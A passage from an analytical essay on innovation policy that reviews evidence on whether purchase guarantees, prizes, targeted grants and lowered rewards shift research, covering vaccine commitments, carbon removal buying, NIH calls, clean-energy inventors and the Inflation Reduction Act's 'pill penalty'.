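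Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual. They argue that, at the initial prices, the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life saved, so even a small chance that the commitment sped up the roll-out would justify the expense. That is a good argument for taking the risk, but it doesn't show that the commitment sped up the roll-out.

### Malaria was the original target

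The early proposals focused on malaria, for which there was no vaccine, but planners chose pneumococcal disease, partly because they wanted quick results. Kremer and colleagues distinguish between technologically close targets, such as a pneumococcal vaccine, and distant ones, such as a malaria vaccine. For a close target, most of the research is complete, and the main difficulty is getting companies to build enough capacity. The donor can read the published trials to see whether the vaccine works, but the company knows more about its own costs. For a distant target, the donor knows little about whether an approach will succeed, so paying only for results is more valuable. The donor also knows less about what the product will be like, which is a reason to test whether countries want it by making them pay part of the price.

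A prize or purchase guarantee has to be much larger when the invention is further from completion. A company that has a finished vaccine but needs a $300 million factory to make it would build the factory for a reward of slightly more than $300 million, after production costs. If the company instead had to spend $300 million on research with a one in ten chance of success, the reward would have to exceed $3 billion. If success would also take ten years and the company required a return of 10 per cent a year, the reward would have to be almost $8 billion.

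Dividing the money among several suppliers, as the pilot did, makes the problem worse. Competition keeps prices down, but the first inventor can expect to earn less. Kremer and Glennerster originally intended to concentrate the reward on a single supplier.

Political incentives also favour products that are close to market. Companies with such products have more reason to lobby for a commitment than companies with only an early idea, and few politicians want to work towards a success that may come after they leave office. The pilot therefore largely failed to test the original claim that a guaranteed market can lead companies to invent a vaccine nobody knows how to make.

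### COVID-19 vaccines

The US government ordered COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew whether they would work. *Designing Pull Funding For A COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) recommends having companies bid for purchase commitments, because a government that reimburses costs can't see the true costs. In practice, the government combined purchases with other support. A Congressional Research Service summary, *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*, lists six vaccine candidates that received research funding, money for manufacturing capacity, advance purchase contracts or some combination of these.

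Moderna received nearly $1 billion for research and a contract worth up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, according to *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*. Time reported that Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took no US government money for development. *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection* dates their order, for 100 million doses at $1.95 billion, to 22 July 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore received $19.50 a dose, while Moderna received up to $15, or about $25 with the research money included.

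The FDA authorised both vaccines in December 2020, a week apart, so very fast development was possible with a purchase order and no US research money. But Pfizer could pay for large trials itself, which a small company could not have done, and the German government had given BioNTech a grant. Both vaccines were already in human trials when the US government placed its orders, and both relied on earlier public research into messenger RNA.

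The purchase contracts probably made less difference to research than to manufacturing. In a pandemic, a company with a working vaccine could expect to sell it even without an advance contract, and many scientists had turned to the disease before these contracts existed. But companies normally wait for approval before preparing for production, because a factory built earlier may turn out to be useless. Government money allowed several of them to prepare during the trials. Public money on this scale coincided with extraordinary speed, but we can't separate the effect of the purchase guarantee from that of research grants or the emergency itself.

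### Buying carbon removal before it is cheap

The largest recent test of purchase guarantees outside medicine is in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Unlike a vaccine in a pandemic, carbon removal has few natural customers, because the benefit goes to everyone rather than to the buyer, so a guarantee should make more of a difference. Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that includes Stripe, Google and Shopify, promised in 2022 to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. It added another $915 million in June 2026 (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026).

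Most of Frontier's money is for contracts that pay only when a company delivers. Frontier also makes smaller purchases in advance from younger companies and gives research grants, so it too mixes push and pull. Unlike the pneumococcal pilot, which offered the same terms to anyone who met a standard, Frontier negotiates with companies it has selected. It therefore has to pick winners, which the original design was meant to avoid.

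By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal for $679 million, or roughly $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, about 5 per cent of the total, and about 70 per cent of that since November 2025. Frontier's *Progress* (2026) warns that some of the rest may come late or not at all. In a letter to buyers, Frontier (2026) attributes the 2025 delays to equipment that lost performance as companies scaled it up, slow verification and waits for carbon storage sites. Companies also started building plants in 2025 with a planned capacity of 1.4 million tons a year.

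Frontier says that the number of companies working on carbon removal has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds, using more than 20 approaches. Frontier's promise to buy may have caused much of this growth, but there is no comparison group to show how much. Over the same period, more than 350 other new corporate buyers bought almost four million tons, over twice as much as Frontier's members contracted for, and several governments passed laws that create demand. Some of the approaches apply known industrial processes to a new purpose, such as fitting carbon capture to plants that burn waste. The guarantee may have made these projects worth building without leading anyone to invent a new technique.

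One of Frontier's observations suggests a limit to what a general promise to buy can do. Frontier examined more than 500 companies and found only a handful working on a method it considers very promising, which is to grind up alkaline rock and leave it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide. Frontier then studied the method and looked for ways to speed up progress. Its new money will go mainly to 10 to 15 larger projects close to commercial scale, a shift towards the kind of target used in the pneumococcal pilot.

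### Medals at English farm shows

Evidence on prizes goes back further and has better comparison groups. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held yearly contests for farm machinery and announced the prizes a year in advance. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with British patents. They measured the effect of prizes by comparing patenting in each of 12 technology categories across years with different prizes, allowing for changes common to all categories and for each category's own trend.

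Between 1856 and 1872, the Society rotated its prizes through three categories in an order it had set in 1855: machines that till and drain the soil, machines that cultivate and harvest crops, and machines that prepare crops for market or food for cattle. Inventors' progress is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle, so the Society probably wasn't choosing categories where invention was already taking off, which would have made this comparison misleading.

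Over the full century, the prizes had no measurable effect on the number of patents. In the rotation years, doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1 per cent more patents, and each additional medal with 8 per cent more. Among patents valuable enough for their owners to pay £50 to renew, the increase was 18 per cent for each medal and 23 per cent for a gold medal. These two results weakened once Brunt and colleagues also accounted for prize money. The gold medal figure also rests on few cases, because in their records the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century.

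The fixed rotation also made it easier for inventors to time their patents to the trials. An inventor with a new plough in 1857 could wait for the next plough trials before patenting it. Patents would then rise in the trial year and fall in the years before, even if nobody invented anything extra. The law encouraged this by letting inventors exhibit an unpatented machine if they applied for a patent within six months of the show. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that delayed inventions and a greater readiness to patent could explain part of the increase. It is hard to tell how much, because every group of machines had its turn within three years, which left no group without prizes for comparison.

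Brunt and colleagues also checked whether the prizes had merely moved inventors between fields. Inventors who appeared repeatedly in the records were not measurably more likely to switch to a category when it offered prizes, but the estimates are imprecise and don't rule out some switching. Patenting also rose among inventors who never entered the contests. They suggest that these inventors learned from the prize list which machines farmers wanted. These inventors had less reason to time their patents to a show, so their response is some of the better evidence that the prizes encouraged new work.

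The cash prizes were too small to pay for much research. The average prize was about a third of the price of one machine, and manufacturers complained that even the winners could not recover their costs. Doubling the number of cash prizes attracted 23 per cent more entrants, but larger prizes did not attract more. Medals still had commercial value because winners could advertise the Society's approval, so entrants who seemed to want prestige were partly hoping for sales.

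A prize can also draw an existing invention to a new place. In 1876 a representative of the Society saw American harvesters in Philadelphia that bound the cut corn automatically. The Society offered a gold medal for such a machine in 1877, but the judges decided none of the entries worked well enough. The American inventor Cyrus McCormick won the medal in 1878 with an improved machine. The contest may have hastened the improvement, but the basic machine already existed.

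### Publicity, and who wins

The Great Exhibition, held at London's Crystal Palace in 1851, awarded prizes to inventions that already existed, and the prizes carried no money. Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, compared prize-winning technologies with other exhibits and found that US patenting rose by 40 per cent more for the winners after 1851. Differences in earlier trends and in patent quality don't explain the result, though the judges may still have recognised which fields were about to grow. Evidence from technologies that appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggests that publicity was an important reason for the effect.

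Other historical prizes did less well. In *Going for Gold*, Khan (2021) studied prizes at industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874. Winners tended to come from wealthier and more privileged backgrounds than patentees in general, and the awards were unrelated to the inventions' commercial success. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) recounts how the Royal Society of Arts in London came to believe that its own prizes had done little for technology and turned to lobbying for better patent laws.

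These findings don't directly contradict the evidence from the farm shows, because a contest can attract inventors even if its judges choose badly. The rules also differed. The Royal Society of Arts was hostile to patents, whereas the Agricultural Society let inventors compete for prizes and keep their patents. The Agricultural Society also tested machines on working farms and withheld awards when nothing was good enough, so inventors had more reason to believe that a better machine would win.

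### Scientific topics after a prize

Modern science prizes usually reward completed work, so any effect on research has to come from what other scientists do next. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published extensively. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way for ten years, measured by papers, citations and the number and standing of the scientists involved.

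Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 per cent more papers a year than the matched topics and attracted 37 per cent more newcomers. The results varied widely, and only 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics grew faster than their matches, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect by chance.

Jin and colleagues describe this as a statistical relationship, not a causal one. The experts on prize committees may see that a topic is promising before its publication record shows it. The relationship was also stronger for recent work, but this might be because prizes draw attention to young topics or because committees are good at spotting ones that are about to take off.

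Money seems to have played a small part. Topics grew somewhat more after prizes that came with money, but how recent the work was and whether the prize belonged to a single discipline mattered more. The number of grants also stayed flat after the prizes, at least in the 2,853 topics with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Prize money goes to the winner, so other scientists gain little from it directly and may take it mainly as a sign that the topic is important.

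The growth in papers also overstates how much research the prizes could have added. About 46 per cent of the newcomers to prizewinning topics were publishing their first paper, and might otherwise have begun their careers on another topic. The rest had already published on other topics, and the growth in papers on prizewinning topics doesn't measure how much of that earlier work they gave up.

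## Will researchers change fields for money?

Researchers change direction for money, but mostly in small steps, and in the best-studied case the change faded within about five years. When the rewards in a field rise, most of the extra work comes from people already in it and people starting their careers. Few researchers switch from the competing field. That field can still lose research, because a company can drop one project to pay for another without retraining anyone.

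### The price of a new topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, awards grants in two main ways. In its open competitions, scientists propose whatever they like. In a targeted call, the agency sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Each call offers scientists money to move towards its topic, and they can apply or ignore it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these decisions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

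He first had to measure how far each scientist would have to move. He used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles, and applied it to the text of the call and the scientist's earlier papers. For two documents a and b,

similarity(a, b) = sum over topics of (weight of the topic in a × weight of the topic in b)

A topic gets more weight if the document uses it often and less if it is common in other documents too. The weight is proportional to 1/√f, where f is the topic's frequency in the whole literature. Other things equal, a shared topic that appears in one article in 10,000 adds a hundred times as much to the similarity score as one that appears in one article in 100. Two papers on the same rare virus therefore score as much more similar than two papers that both mention mice.

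Applicants can interpret a call for proposals to suit their own interests, so the gap between the call and their earlier work doesn't exactly match how much they change topic. For scientists who applied, Myers could compare their proposals with their earlier papers. He used the pattern among applicants to predict how much scientists who didn't apply would have had to change topic.

This gave him 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. In his model, scientists apply if the money they expect exceeds the cost of applying, including the cost of changing direction. Their chance of applying therefore depends on how similar the call is to their past work, how much money it offers and how many rivals they expect. Comparing the effects of similarity and money gives the rate at which scientists trade one for the other.

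Generous funding calls attract more applicants, which makes each one less likely to win. Myers estimated the competition each scientist would face by predicting every other scientist's chance of applying, based on the call's features and its similarity to their work, and adding up those chances. In one version of the estimates, leaving out this correction understates the effect of money by about 40 per cent.

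Even with the correction, similarity matters far more than money. The average chance that a scientist applied to a given call was about 5.5 in 10,000. In the corrected version, a call one standard deviation more similar to the scientist's earlier work raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. So a call would need over four standard deviations more money to make up for being one standard deviation less similar.

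A change of direction of one standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of a draft reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Most outsiders would struggle to see a change that small as a change of field. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project. Working on a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be an average distance away, about one standard deviation further than the dengue project. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for a general audience, Myers puts the price of a 30 per cent change at roughly $4 million in expected funds, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants pays.

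Yet he reports that changes of 30 per cent are common in the data. Scientists evidently make them without being paid $4 million, presumably because they have become interested in something new or find the change easy. The estimate describes what it would take to move a typical scientist who has no such reason.

A funder, though, needs only a few good applicants, and it can draw them from scientists whose work is already close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top percentile of similarity raises the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Awards under targeted calls were only 8 to 22 per cent larger than open awards in the same research area and year, depending on how Myers made the comparison, but that was enough to fill the competitions. The average targeted application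 was one of about 25 in its group, of which nine won. Recruiting scientists to a neglected topic from closely related fields is therefore much cheaper than the $4 million suggests, while recruiting them from distant fields may cost even more.

The estimate probably also includes more than the cost of switching. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fund areas where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have neglected some of these topics because they thought them unpromising, in which case they would have ignored the call even if switching had cost them nothing. Myers recognises that a general dislike of the targeted topics would make scientists look less willing to switch than they are.

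Part of the cost of changing fields is real, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000 and specialised knowledge takes years to acquire. Myers is surprised that funders pay almost nothing towards the change itself. He knows of no grant meant to let a scientist refocus a laboratory rather than produce results in the new area straight away.

### When the grant runs out

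Myers tested whether targeted grants change what scientists work on by comparing winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. This is possible at the NIH because reviewers who specialise in a branch of science score each proposal, but the money comes from an institute devoted to a group of diseases, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of being funded because one institute has more money to spend that year.

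Winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years, apparently around the time the grants ended. In Myers's data, a grant's total value was nearly five times its first-year value, which suggests that grants typically ran for about five years.

Such a difference can disappear in two ways. Winners may have gone back to their old subjects, which is Myers's interpretation, and he suggests that a lasting change may take much larger sums. Losers may also have caught up, since they could revise a rejected proposal and submit it to an open competition. If many did, the call may have had a lasting effect on everyone who wrote a proposal, which a comparison of winners with losers would miss.

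This result appears to conflict with path dependence. Aghion and colleagues found that carmakers kept patenting the kinds of technology they had patented before, so five years of work on a new topic should make a sixth year more attractive. Perhaps one grant builds too little expertise to outweigh what a scientist learned over the previous twenty years. The NIH evidence is a reason not to assume that a short push will be self-sustaining.

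In the published version of his paper, Myers concludes that targeted grants may still be worth the extra expense because more productive scientists pursue them. Before the decision, applicants to targeted and open competitions had published almost the same number of papers as first or last author, averaging 17.3 and 17.5. Afterwards, the targeted applicants averaged 10.3 and the open applicants 9.0. With his fullest set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised the standing of the journals in which scientists published by about 7 per cent, so any advantage lies in the number of papers. The conclusion isn't very firm, since his 2018 draft had put the costs and benefits of the two kinds of research at about the same level.

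### The pivot penalty

Scientists who change fields also risk producing less influential work, which Hill and co-authors (2025) call the "pivot penalty". In a study of about 30 million papers and patents from 1970 to 2020, they found that papers further from their author's earlier work tended to have less impact, by measures such as citations. The penalty appeared across career stages and disciplines and has grown over time. It persisted even during the rush to COVID-19 research, when hardly anyone doubted the subject's importance.

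Selection may explain some of this. Scientists whose work is going well have little reason to change fields, so those who move may include many whose next paper would have disappointed anyway. In Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'*, the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu accepts that newcomers often lack expertise but thinks that scientists also ignore good work by people whose names they don't know. This matters to funders because training can teach newcomers the skills they lack but does much less to build their reputations.

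Doctoral admissions can help separate the two explanations, because applicants have hardly any reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who change discipline already face a penalty at this stage. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of it. This suggests connections matter, although such a letter may also be good evidence that the applicant knows the subject. The admissions committees were not simply prejudiced, because pivoters who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

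Resistance from established researchers can also keep outsiders away. Myers cites work by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that researchers from neighbouring fields moved in after a scientist's untimely death. The pay for working in the field had not been raised, but a gatekeeper or strong competitor was gone.

If scientists expect a pivot penalty, the price that Myers measured includes it. A grant then has to compensate them for fewer citations and a weaker position in the next competition, as well as for new equipment. The penalty may be another reason why five years of funding doesn't keep them in the new field.

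### Where clean inventors come from

Inventors in companies might be easier to redirect than professors, since an employer can reassign them. Dugoua and Gerarden tested this by following individuals instead of firms. They identified 873,256 people who applied for at least one patent on electricity generation in an OECD country after 1990. They classed renewable and nuclear technologies as clean and burning fossil fuels as dirty. A third category, grey, covered efficiency improvements, as well as electricity from biomass and waste.

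Most of these inventors specialise. Of those active in an average year, 30 per cent had patented only clean energy technologies in the previous three years, 60 per cent had patented only grey or dirty ones, and 10 per cent had patented both.

Dugoua and Gerarden then estimated how inventors respond to the price of natural gas, which competes with clean electricity. They assigned each inventor the gas price faced by the companies that inventor patented with, based on where those companies file their patents. When gas was 10 per cent more expensive, the average inventor who had already patented in clean energy produced about 5 per cent more clean patents the following year. The response was slightly larger when they weighted patents by citations, so the additional patents don't seem to be trivial.

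They also counted the people filing their first clean patent. Over three years, a 10 per cent higher gas price led to about 6 per cent more such people who had never patented anything and nearly 5 per cent more who had patented only grey or dirty energy technologies. Inventors from outside energy showed no clear response.

Dugoua and Gerarden combined these results to calculate the effect of permanently raising the price of gas by the cost of its carbon emissions, at $51 a tonne of carbon dioxide. This would add 54 per cent to the average price in 2014. Over ten years, clean patenting would be 26 per cent higher, or roughly a third higher in another version of the paper. If the elasticities stay constant over so large a price rise, the 26 per cent becomes about 23. The table compares the sources of these additional patents with those of clean inventions in general.

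| Inventor's earlier patents | Share of all clean inventions | Share of the additional ones |
|---|---|---|
| Some in clean energy | 46% | 71% |
| None at all | 32% | 23% |
| Outside energy only | 19% | About zero |
| In grey or dirty energy, but not clean | 4% | 7% |

Higher gas prices therefore produce more clean inventions mainly because people who already work on them invent more. Inventors who switch from fossil fuels and efficiency supply one in fifteen of the additional inventions. People from outside energy account for nearly a fifth of all clean inventions, but they seem to enter the field for reasons unrelated to gas prices. In the published version, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) argue that the results strengthen the case for government intervention. The 2023 paper specifically recommends policies that increase the supply of clean inventors.

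The small number of converts understates how much inventors shift their attention from dirty to clean work. Experienced clean inventors produced 46 per cent of clean inventions, and 16 of those percentage points came from people who had also patented in grey or dirty energy. If such an engineer shifts time from gas turbines to wind turbines, the study counts more output from an existing clean inventor and no conversion. Mistakes in matching names also put some inventors in the wrong category. Patent offices don't give inventors a unique number, and the standard database had no harmonised name for 70 per cent of the people in the sample, so Dugoua and Gerarden had to match names by spelling. An experienced inventor whose name appears in two spellings may be counted as a beginner.

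People starting their careers may be the most important channel for redirection. A graduate engineer who joins a solar company might otherwise have joined an oil company. Patent records can't show this shift, because the engineer never patented anything for the oil industry. Such choices would help explain why fields follow society's needs even though individual researchers are so hard to move. Bhattacharya and Packalen found that biomedical research as a whole turns towards diseases that become more common.

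### What the old field loses

In a survey Roediger-Schluga published in 2003, most of the Austrian companies said they had cancelled or postponed other research to make room for environmental work after new limits on solvent vapours. Economists who model climate policy disagree widely about how often this happens. Some assume a fixed number of researchers, so that every hour spent on clean energy is taken from other research, and conclude that induced innovation does little for welfare. Others assume that clean energy research and other research grow together, and find much larger benefits.

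In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (2009), the working paper behind their 2012 article, Popp and Newell first looked for the displaced research in other industries. They used research spending in 16 American industries from 1983 to 1997, with data for seven of them going back to 1973. In industries that did little energy research, total research spending did not fall when energy research rose elsewhere in the economy.

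Popp and Newell call their results ambiguous on whether companies cut other projects to fund energy research. In industries that did a lot of energy research, total research spending did not measurably rise with national spending on energy research, which suggests that they did. But each additional dollar of national energy research is spread over several industries, so no single industry's spending should rise by a full dollar. When Popp and Newell allowed for this, their estimates became too imprecise to be useful.

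They then turned to the patents of individual firms. Among 31 companies working on alternative energy, each additional energy patent went with slightly more than one fewer patent on something else. At face value, energy research displaced other research completely. The result was statistically clear only when they controlled separately for each year, and it weakened when they dropped the previous year's patents from the model. Among 13 car industry firms they found no evidence of displacement, but they had fewer than half as many observations and trusted this result less. (The evidence that carmakers' dirty patents fall when fuel becomes more expensive is also doubtful.)

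Popp and Newell offer a plausible reason for the difference. A company that can borrow or has plenty of cash can pursue every project that looks profitable, while one that is short of money has to choose among them. The carmakers were larger than the energy companies, with more than double the assets on average. The energy companies also patented more after their sales rose, as one would expect if a lack of money had been holding back their research. But Popp and Newell don't put much weight on this because they found no such link with profits.

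Twelve of the energy firms were oil refiners, including Chevron and Texaco, and their patents give some idea of what was lost. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of the refiners' patents, refining made up a smaller share (a correlation of −0.70). Between 1973 and 1987, when alternative energy boomed and collapsed, the correlation between its share and drilling's was −0.65. A government that wants less fossil fuel would welcome both losses. But shares must add up to 100 per cent, so when one rises the others must fall on average. The patent counts in all the categories rose and fell together.

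About two-thirds of the refiners' alternative energy patents were for turning coal into gas or liquid fuel. High oil prices rewarded any substitute for oil, clean or not, so they moved the refiners' researchers from one fossil fuel to another.

Whether displacement is harmful depends on the value of the displaced work. Later inventors cited alternative energy patents more often than these companies' other patents, and across a wider range of technologies. But Popp and Newell found no such advantage over the kinds of patents that energy research was most likely to displace.

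### Higher pay or more researchers?

Most research spending goes on salaries. If the number of qualified people can't grow quickly, part of a subsidy goes to bidding up the pay of the same people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence. The column *rerouting the pork barrel* adds that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not. A general rise in engineers' pay would not have produced that pattern.

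Suppose a research programme spends $100 million a year on 500 scientists who cost $200,000 each. The government raises the budget by 10 per cent, and competition for scientists raises their pay by 3 per cent. The programme can now afford 534 scientists, an increase of 6.8 per cent. Assuming that 10 per cent more money buys 10 per cent more research would overstate the increase by almost half. Goolsbee estimates that conventional evaluations of research policy may overstate its effects by 30 to 50 per cent for this reason.

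Private companies also have to pay the extra 3 per cent. With an unchanged budget, they can employ about 3 per cent fewer scientists, even if they have nothing to do with the programme. This crowding out is hard to detect by comparing subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones, because both face the higher wages. Many of the elasticities for energy and drugs come from similar comparisons, which remove any change that affected everyone in the same year. They may measure the shift towards the favoured field quite well but overstate the growth of research as a whole. Acemoglu and Linn's drug estimates fell sharply when they stopped adjusting for common changes, which is consistent with this.

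The shortage should ease with time, because higher pay attracts students, but the doubling of the US NIH budget over five years, around the turn of the century, suggests that the delay matters. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept rising steadily after 1999 but did not accelerate rapidly. It argues that a slower build-up would have raised costs less, since people and equipment take time to arrive, and would have avoided the disruption when growth stopped. Nobody can check what a slower increase would have achieved, and papers lag funding by some years, but the argument fits Goolsbee's evidence.

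### Which research moved and which was added?

To show that research moved between fields, a study must find a gain in one and a matching loss in another, and few studies measure the loss. The most direct evidence, though statistically weak, comes from the alternative energy companies, whose other research seems to have shrunk by about as much as their energy research grew. If the NIH's budget is fixed, its targeted grants also move research, because money set aside for one topic is no longer available to the open competitions. Winning applicants publish more than losing ones, but the NIH could also have bought additional papers by funding someone else.

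The extra output of experienced clean inventors is the part of the increase most likely to be new research rather than research moved from other fields. These inventors may have received more assistants and better equipment, or finished ideas that were not worth patenting while gas was cheap. But Dugoua and Gerarden's main estimates count only clean patents, so they would not show whether some of these inventors neglected other work. Goolsbee's evidence makes it unlikely that most of the increase was additional for the economy as a whole, at least at first, because any assistants they hired came from a research workforce that grows slowly. Over a decade or more, new graduates can enlarge that workforce, so a lasting incentive can add research as well as move it.

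The losses may also fall on fields other than the competing technology. If clean energy attracts graduates who would have become software engineers, or draws money from whatever an energy company can most easily postpone, fossil fuel research may hardly shrink. Subsidising an alternative is therefore a much more reliable way to expand research on it than to reduce research on the technology it competes with.

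## Can lower rewards, liability or withdrawn funding push research away?

A more direct way to shrink a field is to make work in it less profitable, riskier or harder to fund. Economists have studied such deterrents much less than incentives. In the two clearest cases, American output in the targeted field fell more than a third below what researchers would have expected. Output recovered within a few years in one case because scientists found other money and foreign partners, and in the other only after Congress removed the deterrent.

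### Pills, biologics and Medicare's price negotiations

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends most on. Small-molecule drugs, which patients mostly take as pills, can face a negotiated price nine years after approval. Biologics, which manufacturers make from living cells, are exempt for 13 years. If lower rewards push research away, research on small molecules should fall by more than research on biologics. Drug companies call the difference a "pill penalty", and according to *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare*, some members of Congress and the Trump administration have joined them in proposing 13 years for both.

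Medicare's first negotiated prices, for ten drugs, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KFF's *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation*. Any earlier change in research was therefore a response to losses that companies expected.

Much of the evidence for a large effect comes from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research organisation that drug companies fund. Its study *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025) counted industry-funded trials of approved cancer drugs from July 2014 to August 2024. After the law passed, the monthly average fell by 45.3 per cent for small molecules and 32.5 per cent for biologics. Using biologics as the comparison group, the study estimates that small molecules lost an extra 4.5 trials a month. NPC's update, *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), extends the data to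 June 2025 and finds falls of 40.7 and 36.3 per cent, with an extra loss of 3.4 trials a month for small molecules.

Most of that extra loss arises because companies were already starting more small-molecule trials. The totals in the update imply that before the law they started about 24 small-molecule cancer trials a month and 17 biologic ones. If both had fallen by 36.3 per cent, small molecules would still have lost about 2.4 more trials a month than biologics. The remaining one trial a month reflects a steeper percentage fall. Small-molecule trials ended up about 7 per cent lower than if they had fallen by the same percentage as biologics, compared with 19 per cent in the earlier study.

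The overall decline is harder to attribute to the law. Across all types of approved drug, companies started 144.2 trials a month before the law and 91.5 after it, a fall of 36.6 per cent. Government-funded trials, which the law should hardly affect, fell by 28.3 per cent. If industry trials would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage, the law reduced them by only about 11 per cent. NPC replies that government trials had been declining slowly for years and did not fall measurably faster after the law, while the monthly number of industry trials dropped immediately by 11.9 and then by a further 1.4 each month. But there were fewer than 20 government trials a month, so a modest change would be hard to detect.

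The way NPC selected the trials also exaggerates the decline. The update includes only trials of drugs that had won approval by March 2026, when NPC extracted the data. A drug first tested in 2015 had 11 years to win approval, but one first tested in 2024 had two at most, so its trials are almost certainly missing. The data would therefore include fewer trials from recent years even if the law had changed nothing, and the shortfall would widen towards the end, as it does here. Patent counts have the same problem near the end of a database. The comparison between small molecules and biologics is more trustworthy, because both lose recent trials in this way.

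So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and her colleagues avoided this problem by counting all industry-sponsored trials between 2015 and 2024. In an interview on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, Kang says that the number of new trials returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level and remained stable. Companies with drugs in the negotiations started fewer trials, but other companies made up the difference. The negotiating companies have old best-sellers, many of which will soon lose their patents, so they may have had other reasons to cut back.

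NPC objects that a count of all trials includes many that the law gives companies little reason to cancel. The objection is fair, because the law particularly discourages further research on drugs that are already on sale. The nine years run from a drug's first approval, so a company that wins approval for a new use in year six has only three years to sell the drug for that use at the full price. If both findings are right, companies have moved from testing approved drugs for new uses to testing new drugs, with little change in the total amount of research.

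### What investors did

Investors choose which drugs to fund years before companies run large trials, so their behaviour could show redirection earlier. Schulthess, O'Loughlin and colleagues (2025), in *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*, tracked 619 investments in 161 drugs in early trials at companies worth up to $2 billion. Investment in small molecules fell by 68 per cent, from a peak of $2 billion to $640 million in 2024. Biologics received $6.5 billion that year.

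Both totals are weaker evidence than they appear. Three deals of over $1 billion each account for the rise in biologics, and the median investment in biologics fell too. The 2024 figures also stop in June. In the preprint, Schulthess and colleagues describe the totals as annual, so they seem to have compared half of 2024 with a full year at the peak. If investment had continued at the same pace, small molecules would have received about $1.3 billion by December, 36 per cent below the peak.

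Investments in small molecules shrank for diseases that mainly affect people over 65, who are likely to be on Medicare, but not measurably for other diseases. This is better evidence because a general slump in biotechnology would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the result for older people's diseases is only just statistically significant. Schulthess and colleagues also date the law's effect from September 2021, when Congress first considered a forerunner of the law. Biotechnology funds raised $31 billion that year and only $21 billion in 2023, so the slump overlaps almost entirely with the period they attribute to the law.

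Merck, Amgen, AbbVie, Eli Lilly and other sponsors paid for the study and employed its five researchers as consultants. Baser, Rodchenko and Yuce give the same 68 per cent in *INFLATION REDUCTION ACT "PILL PENALTY" AND SMALL-MOLECULE INNOVATION*, but they compiled published data, so this is not independent confirmation. They also report a survey in which 87 per cent of drug company executives said they had changed their research or launch plans. Executives know their own plans, but they have an interest in getting the law changed.

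Studies of total investment find no such decline. The economist Rena Conti told a Senate committee in 2024 that she and her colleagues had found little evidence of a meaningful fall in venture capital for new drugs. *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* reports that drug companies' research spending and investment in biotechnology were higher in the six quarters after the law passed than in the six before. These findings are strong evidence against a collapse in total investment, but the total can rise even as money moves from pills to biologics.

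### How many drugs will the law cost?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in July 2022 that a draft of the law would lead to about two fewer new drugs in the first decade, five fewer in the second and eight fewer in the third. Philipson, Ling and Chang (2023), in *The Impact of Price Setting at 9 Years on Small Molecule Innovation*, predict a much larger loss of 79 new small-molecule drugs and 109 new uses for existing ones over 20 years. PhRMA, the drug industry's main lobbying group, partly funded their work.

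They calculate that the law will reduce American revenue from small molecules by 8.0 per cent, and multiply this by an elasticity of 1.54 to get a 12.3 per cent fall in research spending. This elasticity is slightly above the top of the range that Filson and colleagues defend for new drugs. An elasticity of 0.5 would give a 4 per cent fall in research spending and a loss of about 26 new drugs instead of 79.

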